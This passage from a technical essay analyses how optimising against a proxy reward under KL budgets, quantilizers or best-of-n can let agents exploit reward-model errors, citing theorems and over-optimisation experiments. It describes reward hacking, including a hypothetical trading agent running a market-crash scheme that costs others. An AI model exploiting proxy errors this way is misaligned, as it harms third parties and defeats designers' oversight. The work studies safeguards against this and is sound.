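No argument from KL divergence alone can bound the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it and an arbitrarily large mean. The construction multiplies the probability of every value above a high threshold t by a constant factor, so that their total probability becomes k/t, for any chosen k. Because these values are all at least t, the mean rises by about k or more. If F(t) is the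 original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about (k/t) log(1/F(t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the cost of an action under the base policy exceeds t million dollars with probability 1/t², for every t ≥ 1. The average cost is then $2 million. Each policy in the table raises it to about $102 million.

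| Threshold ($ million) | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Density ratio above it | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 5% | 50,000 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 0.005% | 50 million | 0.0008 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.00005% | 5 billion | 0.00001 |

The harm stays the same down the table, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero and the density ratio rises. A cap on the density ratio, such as a quantilizer's 1/q, would rule out all four policies. With a cap of 10, the expected cost could not exceed $20 million.

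The exponential distribution marks the boundary. If the cost exceeds t with probability exp(−√t) under the base policy, shifting enough probability above t to raise the average cost by k produces a divergence of about k/√t, which vanishes as t grows. If that probability is exp(−t), the divergence is about k however large t is. Raising the average of such a cost from 1 to 101 takes at least 95 nats.

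Kwa and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with reward, treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while its true utility stays close to that of the base policy. A language model that only writes text can produce the required distribution over texts, because the text so far and the token it chooses fully determine the next state. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, since the agent only fails to improve on the base policy. A real catastrophe requires true utility to have a heavy lower tail, as it does in the table.

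Whether rewards or costs have such tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia scores and the scores of the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences raised the reward only from 0.33 to 2.24. The sequence it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

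This is fairly good evidence that KL regularisation faced no extreme tail in those two models. But it covers only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models are small and several years old. It also concerns only the reward, and a hidden cost can have a heavy tail even if the reward doesn't. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, which matters for a trading agent.

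### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues reach a much more favourable result when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. In that case, true utility grows without limit as the temperature falls, provided that it has no upper bound. The last step of their printed proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but a direct argument works whenever Z is finite at every temperature. For true utility V and error X, the soft policy's weight exp((V + X)/τ) is the product of exp(V/τ) and exp(X/τ). When V and X are independent under the base policy, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the agent's true utility is the same as if its reward had no error.

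Independence is a strong assumption, and an error that averages to zero is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when true utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Choosing actions with extremely high proxy scores then mostly selects actions in that range, because large errors occur only there. Kwa and colleagues give the resulting average utility as 0. It should be 1, because higher utility within the range still makes a high score more likely. With either value, average utility stops growing as the proxy score rises.

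Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. That result is hard to reconcile with this example. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, they construct a case of over-optimisation whose rate is inversely proportional to the heaviness of the error's tail.

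### Replacing the KL budget

A later reply keeps the idea of a divergence budget but changes the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that KL fails and propose the Rényi divergence of some order α above 1,

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(a) (π(a)/π₀(a))^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. Intermediate orders, including α = 2, which corresponds to the chi-squared penalty, penalise large ratios more than KL does but don't rule them out.

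Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget keeps the expected reward finite if the probability that the reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ above zero. Their upper bound on the increase in expected reward grows with the budget, with exponent 1/θ, so it is weaker for heavier tails. The bound also contains constants that remain when the budget is zero, so it rules out an unlimited increase but doesn't show that a small budget keeps the increase small. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

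Power-law costs fall outside this theorem, but Hölder's inequality covers many of them:

E_π[c] ≤ E_{π₀}[c^(α/(α−1))]^((α−1)/α) × exp((α − 1)D_α(π‖π₀)/α).

For the power-law cost in the table, α = 3 gives a limit of 2.52 exp(2D₃/3) million dollars. To choose α, the designer needs some idea of how heavy the tail is, because the average on the right-hand side must be finite.

### What the KL-regularised optimum can do

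The theorem about heavy tails shows that a small KL budget permits extremely harmful policies, but not that an agent would choose one. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their low-divergence policies. They say that these are only one family among many with high reward, and that the result of optimisation would depend on how training proceeds.

There is good reason to worry if the reward itself is heavy-tailed, because under a KL budget the agent can always gain more by moving probability further into the tail, and under a KL penalty Z is infinite and no optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality frees more of the KL budget than exploiting errors less often, for the same loss of reward. They therefore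 expect quality to fall back to about the base level, though their argument is informal.

A bounded reward changes the situation completely. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest proxy rewards. The density ratio of π_τ is exp(r(a)/τ)/Z, and since Z is a weighted average of the same exponentials, the ratio always lies between exp(−R/τ) and exp(R/τ). *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) states this for rewards between 0 and 1. For any non-negative cost c,

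E_{π_τ}[c] ≤ exp(R/τ) E_{π₀}[c].

This bound has the same form as the quantilizer's guarantee, with exp(R/τ) in place of 1/q. It requires only that the reward be bounded and places no condition on the tail of the cost, so the power-law cost in the table would average at most 2 exp(R/τ).

For the trading agent at τ = 1, R is 4 and the cap is 55. The expected cost to others can therefore rise from $20,000 to at most $1.1 million. It actually rises to $0.72 million, because the agent runs the crash scheme 36 times as often as the traders do. An arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence could raise the expected cost to $5.6 million.

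The cap on the density ratio also limits the KL divergence. The logarithm of the ratio is never above R/τ, so its average isn't either. At high temperatures a second bound is tighter. As λ = 1/τ rises from zero, the KL divergence of π_τ from π₀ grows at a rate of λ times the variance of the reward under π_τ. A quantity with range R has a variance of at most R²/4, and adding up the growth from zero to 1/τ gives R²/(8τ²). Hence

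KL(π_τ‖π₀) ≤ min(R/τ, R²/(8τ²)).

*Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of data privacy, contains the exact worst case for two distributions whose log ratio varies by at most η:

η/(exp(η) − 1) + log((exp(η) − 1)/η) − 1.

With η = R/τ, this is 0.123 nats at η = 1 and 6.7 nats at η = 10. The simple bound gives 0.125 and 10 nats.

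Knowing only the KL divergence of π_τ gives a much looser bound on the probability of a rare event than knowing the form of the soft policy. At R/τ = 1, the soft policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.00027%. A KL limit of 0.123 nats alone would allow 1.4%, about 5,000 times as much.

The cap weakens quickly as the temperature τ falls, because halving τ squares it. For the trading agent, the cap is about 3,000 at τ = 0.5 and e^40 at τ = 0.1, which is too large to rule out anything of interest. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions and a uniform base policy, keeping the reward gap at 0.01 required a temperature of 0.087, which gives a cap of about 98,000.

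A bounded reward has two further limits. First, clipping a reward may itself misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Second, the cap applies to π_τ itself, which training only approximates. If an agent's penalised score is within δ of the best possible, its divergence from π_τ is at most δ/τ. When the hidden cost is heavy-tailed under the base policy, it is heavy-tailed under π_τ too, so even an extremely small δ puts no limit on the agent's expected hidden cost. Training on a bounded reward doesn't directly encourage the agent to seek out the tail, but a nearly perfect training score doesn't prove that the agent has avoided it.

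### Total variation distance and impossible actions

Given these weaknesses, one might prefer a simpler measure of closeness, such as the total variation distance, ½ Σ |π(a) − π₀(a)|, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one policy into the other. If this distance is at most δ, no event's probability can rise by more than δ, so the expected value of a bounded cost cannot rise by more than δ times the cost's range.

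But total variation counts every move of probability equally, whether it goes to a common action or to one the base policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under a total variation limit takes probability from the lowest-reward actions and gives all of it to reward-optimal ones. This happens even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. If the designer fears reward-optimal behaviour, this is the worst possible way for the agent to use the deviation it is allowed.

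The trading agent at τ = 1 has a total variation distance of 0.24 from the traders. It moves nearly all of that probability from holding the index fund to trading on news, and it runs the crash scheme only 0.36% of the time. An agent that maximised profit under a total variation limit of 0.24 would move all 24 percentage points to the crash scheme, for an expected cost of $48 million.

The divergence KL(π‖π₀) discourages an agent from moving probability to actions that the base policy rarely takes. Moving probability p to an action that the base policy takes with probability ε adds about p log(p/ε) to the divergence, and this amount grows without limit as ε approaches zero. An agent with finite divergence therefore never takes an action that the base policy never takes. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the base policy's actions, so it gives no weight to actions the base policy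 never takes. An agent could take such an action 10% of the time with a reverse divergence of only 0.105 nats.

A finite limit on KL divergence from the base policy rules out an event completely only if the event's base probability is exactly zero. If the base probability is ε > 0, making the event certain takes a KL divergence of at least ln(1/ε), which is 13.8 nats when ε is one in a million and 230 nats when ε is 10^−100.

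## Quantilizers, KL regularisation and best-of-n at equal budgets

Quantilizers and KL regularisation each give the highest expected proxy reward possible under a limit on distance from the base policy, but they measure that distance differently. The quantilizer is optimal under a cap on the density ratio, as the cap-filling argument showed. The KL-regularised optimum π_τ is optimal under a KL budget. To see why, suppose that π_τ has a divergence of K from the base policy, and let π be any policy whose divergence is at most K. No policy has a higher penalised score than π_τ, so

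E_π[r] ≤ E_{π_τ}[r] − τ(K − KL(π‖π₀)) ≤ E_{π_τ}[r].

Which method looks better therefore depends on which budget the comparison holds fixed.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n actions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no training, which makes it popular for use with language models. The chance that an action appears among n draws is at most n times its base probability, so the density ratio never exceeds n.

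The KL divergence is also easy to calculate if no two actions tie and each has a negligible probability. Let u be an action's rank, meaning the share of the base policy's probability on actions that score no higher. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its density ratio at rank u is nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, and the divergence is therefore

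log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. Many papers had treated it as always exact. In their example, the base policy chooses between a good and a bad output with equal probability. Best-of-n then picks the good one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so its divergence from the base policy never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

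The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely output. For n = 271, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if δ is below about 7 in 100 million. Long texts often meet that condition, but short answers do not. If the base policy gives the best answer 10% of the time, best-of-271 almost always returns that answer, and the divergence is 2.3 nats, half the formula's value. Mroueh extends the upper bound to infinitely many outputs and to rewards with ties, and shows that the bound is exact for continuous rewards when each output has its own score.

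### The same example under three budgets

Suppose the base policy's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer then has an average reward of 1 − q/2, a KL divergence of log(1/q) and a highest density ratio of 1/q. Best-of-n has an average reward of n/(n + 1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) give exact formulas for the KL-regularised policy π_τ in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. For τ below about 0.1, its average reward is very close to 1 − τ, its KL divergence is very close to log(1/τ) − 1, and its highest density ratio is about 1/τ.

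The last column of the table is the highest density ratio, which is also the worst-case multiplier for a hidden non-negative cost.

| Held equal | Method | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Worst-case cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 4.6 nats | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.9950 | 4.61 | 100 |
| | π_τ, τ = 0.0037 | 0.9963 | 4.61 | 272 |
| | Best-of-271 | 0.9963 | 4.61 | 271 |
| Cap of 100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.9950 | 4.61 | 100 |
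| | π_τ, τ = 0.01 | 0.9900 | 3.61 | 100 |
| | Best-of-100 | 0.9901 | 3.62 | 100 |
| Reward of 0.995 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.9950 | 4.61 | 100 |
| | π_τ, τ = 0.005 | 0.9950 | 4.30 | 200 |
| | Best-of-199 | 0.9950 | 4.30 | 199 |

The quantilizer's reward gap is half that of the other two methods at an equal cap, but about 1.36 times theirs at an equal KL divergence. The rewards differ by at most 0.005, while the worst-case multipliers differ by a factor of up to 2.7. A designer who mainly fears hidden harm therefore gives up very little reward by choosing the quantilizer in this example.

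With a tiny KL budget, the quantilizer gains much less reward than the KL-regularised optimum. At 0.01 nats, it can discard only the bottom 1% of the base distribution, which raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.505, while the KL-regularised optimum reaches 0.541. But the KL-regularised optimum also allows more harm, because it makes the best actions 1.26 times as likely as they are under the base distribution, compared with 1.01 times for the quantilizer.

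### Why best-of-n resembles KL regularisation

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action in its top fraction q by 1/q, regardless of differences in reward among them. Its KL divergence is therefore log(1/q), the highest possible for any policy whose density ratio is capped at 1/q. KL regularisation and best-of-n reach their highest density ratio only at the very top of the ranking, so under strong selection their KL divergence is about one nat less than the logarithm of their cap. At equal KL, their caps are therefore about e times the quantilizer's, or about 272 when the quantilizer's is 100.

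Best-of-n and π_τ are nearly the same distribution here because the density ratio of best-of-n, nuⁿ⁻¹, is close to n exp(−n(1 − u)) near the top of the ranking. The density ratio of π_τ is about (1/τ) exp(−(1 − u)/τ), which is the same function when n = 1/τ. At τ = 0.0037, the divergence of best-of-271 from π_τ is less than 0.00001 nats.

The methods carry different risks of harm depending on where the harmful actions fall in the ranking. The next table gives each policy's chance of choosing from the top of the ranking when all three have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy.

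| Part of the ranking | Base policy | Quantilizer | π_τ or best-of-271 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 24% |
| Top 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 2.7% |

The quantilizer is slightly more dangerous than the others if harmful actions are spread evenly over the top 1%, but less than half as dangerous if they lie in the top 0.1%. Errors in a proxy reward often produce its most extreme scores, so the second case is the greater worry.

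Mroueh compares best-of-n with the KL-constrained optimum by setting n = exp(budget), and bounds the divergence between the two policies. With uniform rewards, however, that choice leaves best-of-n about one nat below the budget, and the divergence between the policies approaches e − 2, or 0.72 nats, as the budget grows. This is consistent with Mroueh's bound, which becomes very large when the temperature is small compared with the range of rewards. Setting n to about exp(budget + 1) matches the budget more closely.

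Large budgets therefore require many samples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the limit of long outputs, in which the number of samples grows exponentially with length and the two policies' divergence per token approaches a constant. Even a budget of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and would require about 60,000 samples for every response.

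### Ranking and scale

A quantilizer and best-of-n use only the ranking of actions by reward, while the KL-regularised optimum also depends on the size of each reward. The uniform example doesn't show this difference because an action's reward there equals its rank.

Suppose an extra action has a base probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 1.1, just above the usual maximum of 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it 0.01% of the time, and best-of-271 chooses it 0.027% of the time. At τ = 0.0037, π_τ chooses it practically always. If the designer instead fixes the KL budget at 4.6 nats and lets the temperature adjust, π_τ chooses it about 16% of the time. Raising the extra action's reward to 1,000 would not change how often the quantilizer or best-of-n chooses it.

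The cap of 272 for π_τ depends on how the rewards are distributed, while the caps of 1/q and n hold for any proxy reward. The quantilizer and best-of-n ignore the size of the high score, which prevents a disaster if the score is an error but means they almost never choose the action even if it really is worth 1,000.

Gui and colleagues give a reason to prefer ranks in language-model training. If the human judgements behind a learned reward show only which of two texts is better, any order-preserving transformation of the reward fits them equally well. They therefore measure performance by win rate, the chance that a text from the new policy scores at least as high as one from the base policy. Win rate equals average rank when rewards are continuous, so the figures in the first table apply to any continuous reward if "expected reward" means win rate and π_τ uses the rank as its reward. Gui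 and colleagues find that best-of-n is within one percentage point of the best possible win rate for its KL divergence. The largest shortfall is at n = 2, where best-of-n has a win rate of 66.7% and the optimum is 67.6%.

Best-of-n can be further from the optimum when measured by the reward itself. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example where plain best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL until n is about 50. The paper proposes choosing one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/τ) instead of always taking the best. The KL divergence between the resulting policy and π_τ falls in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

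Soft best-of-n can only return one of its n draws, so it also keeps the density ratio to at most n at every temperature. In the example with the extra action, soft best-of-n with n = 271 would choose that action with probability at most 0.027%. It therefore approximates KL regularisation while limiting how much one extreme score can raise an action's probability. Aminian and colleagues find that the softer choice reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

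### Implementing the methods

A quantilizer can also draw from the base policy until an action clears the reward threshold for its top fraction. If the threshold is unknown, it can instead draw N actions and choose at random among the best k. On average, an action appears Nπ₀(a) times among the draws, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of selection, so the density ratio never exceeds N/k. In the uniform example, choosing among the best 10 of 1,000 gives an average reward of 0.9945, with the density ratio capped at 100. Best-of-100 has the same cap but an average reward of 0.990.

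A designer can avoid drawing many samples for every response by training a model to imitate the selected samples. Gui and colleagues found that training only on the best of each n samples barely improved the model, so they also trained it to distinguish the best from the worst. With n = 8 on a dialogue task, their method beat the base model more often than did other training methods that changed response length by a similar amount. Quantilizers have no equally established training method. A 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training one as an open problem.

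Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n achieved better win rates at a given KL divergence than KL-regularised reinforcement learning. These results are compatible with π_τ being optimal, because training only approximates π_τ, and a policy that is optimal for reward may not be optimal for win rate.

### Choosing q and τ

A designer who knows that the base policy's expected hidden cost is at most k can choose q to maximise the guaranteed utility. In the uniform example, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). If k is 0.00005, this gives q = 0.01 and a guarantee of 0.990. With the same k, the best guarantee is about 0.986 for both π_τ (at τ = √k) and best-of-n (at n of about 140).

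The designer seldom knows k. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes deriving the strength of optimisation from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases from the same distribution. The designer measures the proxy reward's average error on base-policy actions not used in training, and adds a margin for chance. A quantilizer can multiply the average error by at most 1/q, so these tests determine how small q can be.

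If the bound is on the average distance between the proxy and true utility, the policy with the best guarantee is always a quantilizer. Gillen also considers an agent with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and a bound on how much probability, on average, the agent gives to the true values. The best policy against the worst utility function consistent with that bound is often a quantilizer too, but sometimes it also drops the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too uncertain.

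Under the proposal, strong optimisation requires a very accurate proxy. If the proxy in the uniform example overstates true utility by at most 0.02 on average, the best q is 0.2, with a guaranteed utility of 0.80. To justify q = 0.01, the average overstatement must be at most 0.00005. If no error can exceed 1, establishing that bound with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 tests with no overstatements.

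Theoretical bounds can be looser still. Gillen cites one that limits an image classifier's error to 16%, when its estimated error is 1.8%. A bound nine times too high triples the recommended q. This errs on the side of safety, but it creates pressure to relax the limit. A commenter on Gillen's post warns that designers will always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation, and may notice the harm only after they have gone too far. Gillen hopes that a q derived from theory will be less tempting to change than one chosen by hand.

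KL regularisation has a similar justification, with a different assumption about the errors. Another comment on Gillen's post observes that nearly every form of regularisation is optimal for some worst-case problem. For a single decision, suppose that true utility V satisfies

E_{π₀}[exp((r − V)/τ)] ≤ 1.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then implies that the true utility of any policy π is at least E_π[r] − τKL(π‖π₀), and π_τ maximises this lower bound. The quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit only on the average overstatement, while the KL guarantee requires a limit on an exponential average, which gives large errors far more weight.

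This can also help to set τ. If the error averages zero under the base policy and is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.1, true utility is at least E_π[r] − σ√(2KL). In the uniform example, this lower bound is highest, at 0.75, when τ is about 0.05.

### Should a well-informed agent simply maximise?

Critics object that soft optimisation is unnecessary if the agent represents its uncertainty properly. An agent with accurate probabilities for the true utility of each action would already expect extreme proxy scores to be partly errors, and would do best by maximising expected true utility. For example, if the trading agent knew that the crash scheme costs others $200 million, it would always trade on news and get a true utility of 2, more than any quantilizer in the earlier table achieves.

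The conclusion follows if the agent's probabilities are right. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that they won't be, because the world is much more complicated than any distribution the agent can use. Updating on evidence gives strong guarantees mainly when the agent's initial hypotheses include the truth. Otherwise, its estimates can stay systematically wrong however much evidence it collects. The expected utility it calculates is then another proxy, and maximising it selects for errors in the same way.

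An agent that maximises expected utility can choose a worthless plan even when it gives the true utility function a reasonable share of the probability. Suppose it gives that function a weight of 40% and divides the rest among incorrect alternatives, all on a scale from 0 to 1. One plan scores 0.5 on every function. Another scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others. Their expected scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the second plan.

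Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that this assumes losses are mild. If the second plan scored −10 on the true function because it destroyed something essential, its expected score would be −3.4 and the agent would reject it. Armstrong also suggested defining human preferences by a procedure that constructs them from observations, so that the correct answer is among the hypotheses by definition. These replies require designers to know which losses are severe or to include an enormous range of possible preferences. Demski agreed that such information helps, but doubted that it solves the problem completely.

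Checking estimates against results helps most with common actions. Among 10,000 recorded actions from the base policy, about 100 are in the top 1% by proxy reward, ten in the top 0.1% and one in the top 0.01%. Those records can show whether the top 1% is as good as the proxy predicts, but they provide almost no evidence about the single best action, which a maximiser takes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the whole top 1%, where there are about 100 records, and more records would justify a smaller q. This fits Demski's view that greater certainty about utility permits more optimisation, but never an unlimited amount.

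Demski adds that randomising helps because an adversary who can predict an agent's exact choice can make that choice bad. The quantilizer's guarantee holds when an adversary sets a hidden cost knowing the quantilizer's policy but not which action it will draw, as long as the base policy's expected cost stays low.

A designer can still use what they know about the proxy's errors. If records show that actions scoring above 0.999 have an average true utility of only 0.5, the designer can lower those scores before quantilizing. The 1/q limit then applies to the errors left in the corrected scores.

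## When the reward or the dynamics are estimated from data

The proxy reward is usually a model fitted to data, and its accuracy depends on where the data came from. A language model's reward, for example, is typically fitted to people's choices between pairs of texts written by the base policy. It is most reliable on the kinds of text the base policy often writes, and optimisation moves the agent away from those kinds of text.

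### Two sources of loss

Let V(a) be an action's true utility, r̂(a) the estimate that serves as the proxy reward, and e(a) = r̂(a) − V(a) the error. The agent follows π̂, the KL-regularised optimum for r̂. Its true gap is the best achievable expected utility minus its own. If π* is an optimal policy for V, then

true gap = (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e].

The bracketed term is the loss from regularisation. Because π̂ maximises estimated reward minus the penalty, the coverage argument from the single-decision case shows that this loss is at most τ log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of choosing a truly optimal action.

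The other two terms are the loss from estimation. The agent loses utility if it overrates the actions it takes or underrates the best ones. Suppose the root-mean-square error is s on actions drawn from the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any policy π is at most s√C(π), where

C(π) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a)

is the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio under π. A high coefficient means that the base policy's data cover π badly. If π* is the base policy restricted to the optimal actions, its coefficient is 1/p, so

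true gap ≤ τ log(1/p) + s(√C(π̂) + √(1/p)).

As τ falls, the first term shrinks and C(π̂) grows. The best temperature is therefore usually somewhere in between.

Suppose the base policy takes a good action 10% of the time, and this action has a true utility of 1. Once in 10,000 decisions, the policy takes a worthless action that has an estimated reward of 1.5. Its other actions are also worthless, and all the other estimates are correct.

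| Temperature | KL from base (nats) | Chance of an ordinary worthless action | Chance of the overrated action | Estimated reward | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 2.28 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 2.81 | 0.04% | 12.9% | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 8.73 | 0% | 95.7% | 1.48 | 0.96 |

At high temperatures the agent loses utility mostly by taking ordinary actions, and at low temperatures mostly by taking the overrated one. The estimated reward keeps rising as the temperature falls, so it can't be used to detect the loss. A test on 1,000 of the base policy's actions would miss the error about 90% of the time.

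Better data allow only a slightly lower temperature. If the base policy took the overrated action once in a million decisions instead, the best temperature would fall from 0.15 to 0.10.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true utility would normally require many human judgements, so they replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained proxy models on data labelled by the gold model, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the reasoning that a small model imitating a large one can stand in for a large model imitating people.

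Gao and colleagues described the gold score's gain over the base policy as a function of d = √KL. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where the constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. The curve for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and takes about 7.4 times the peak's divergence to lose its gain. Reinforcement learning thus used more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so KL divergence is a poor common scale for how hard different methods optimise.

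Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score in their set-up but made no measurable difference to the gold score. This is compatible with the theory, since π_τ has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence but not necessarily the highest true utility. A penalty can still keep the policy from moving too far, but on this evidence early stopping would do as well.

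The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods, model sizes and selection among samples.

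Where the reward is wrong matters as much as how often it is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses proxies that reverse the ranking of the best responses. With such a proxy, performance may look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. The divergence is the same whichever responses the proxy misranks, so monitoring it cannot reveal the problem.

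Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can improve on the base policy's average by more than

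σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit in K is the square-root law for sub-Gaussian rewards. The limit in M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The best of about 2pM normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. A proxy built from comparisons among a fixed set of responses comes within a constant factor of the bound.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p = 1, the useful budget is 8.7 nats with 3,000 comparisons, which allows a gain of at most 4.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget rises to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain to 5.2σ.

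Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, although the gold model is a stand-in for people. The theory accounts for a reward model's ability to generalise between similar responses only through p.

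The constructed proxy keeps its guarantee at every KL budget, so its gain levels off instead of collapsing as the budget grows. Limited data alone therefore do not make over-optimisation inevitable, since it also depends on how the agent treats actions it has little evidence about.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty is too small for such actions. The coverage coefficient C(π) determines how well a reward model's accuracy on the base policy's data carries over to π, and it can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed costs, the policy that raised the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 5% had a KL divergence of only 0.49 nats but has a coverage coefficient of about 2,500. The reward model's average error under that policy could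 be 50 times its root-mean-square error on the base policy's data.

Their remedy adds a chi-squared penalty, which is the coverage coefficient up to a constant shift and scale. With z = π(a)/π₀(a), the optimal policy then satisfies

r̂(a) = τ(z + log z) + constant,

where a KL penalty alone would give τ log z. If R is the range of the estimated rewards, no density ratio can exceed 1 + R/τ, compared with exp(R/τ) under a KL penalty. At R/τ = 10, these caps are 11 and about 22,000. The cap also limits hidden non-negative costs in the same way as the quantilizer's 1/q. For the trading agent at τ = 1, it is 5 instead of 55.

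Huang and colleagues build this penalty into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that fits the policy directly to people's choices without training a separate reward model. DPO writes the reward as τ log z plus a constant. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), replaces log z with z + log z and clips extreme values. It keeps the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines the reward.

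Suppose that there are n comparisons and that the method chooses among |Π| policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall against any comparison policy π* is, up to a constant factor, at most

A√(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n) + τC(π*) + A² log(|Π|/δ)/(τn),

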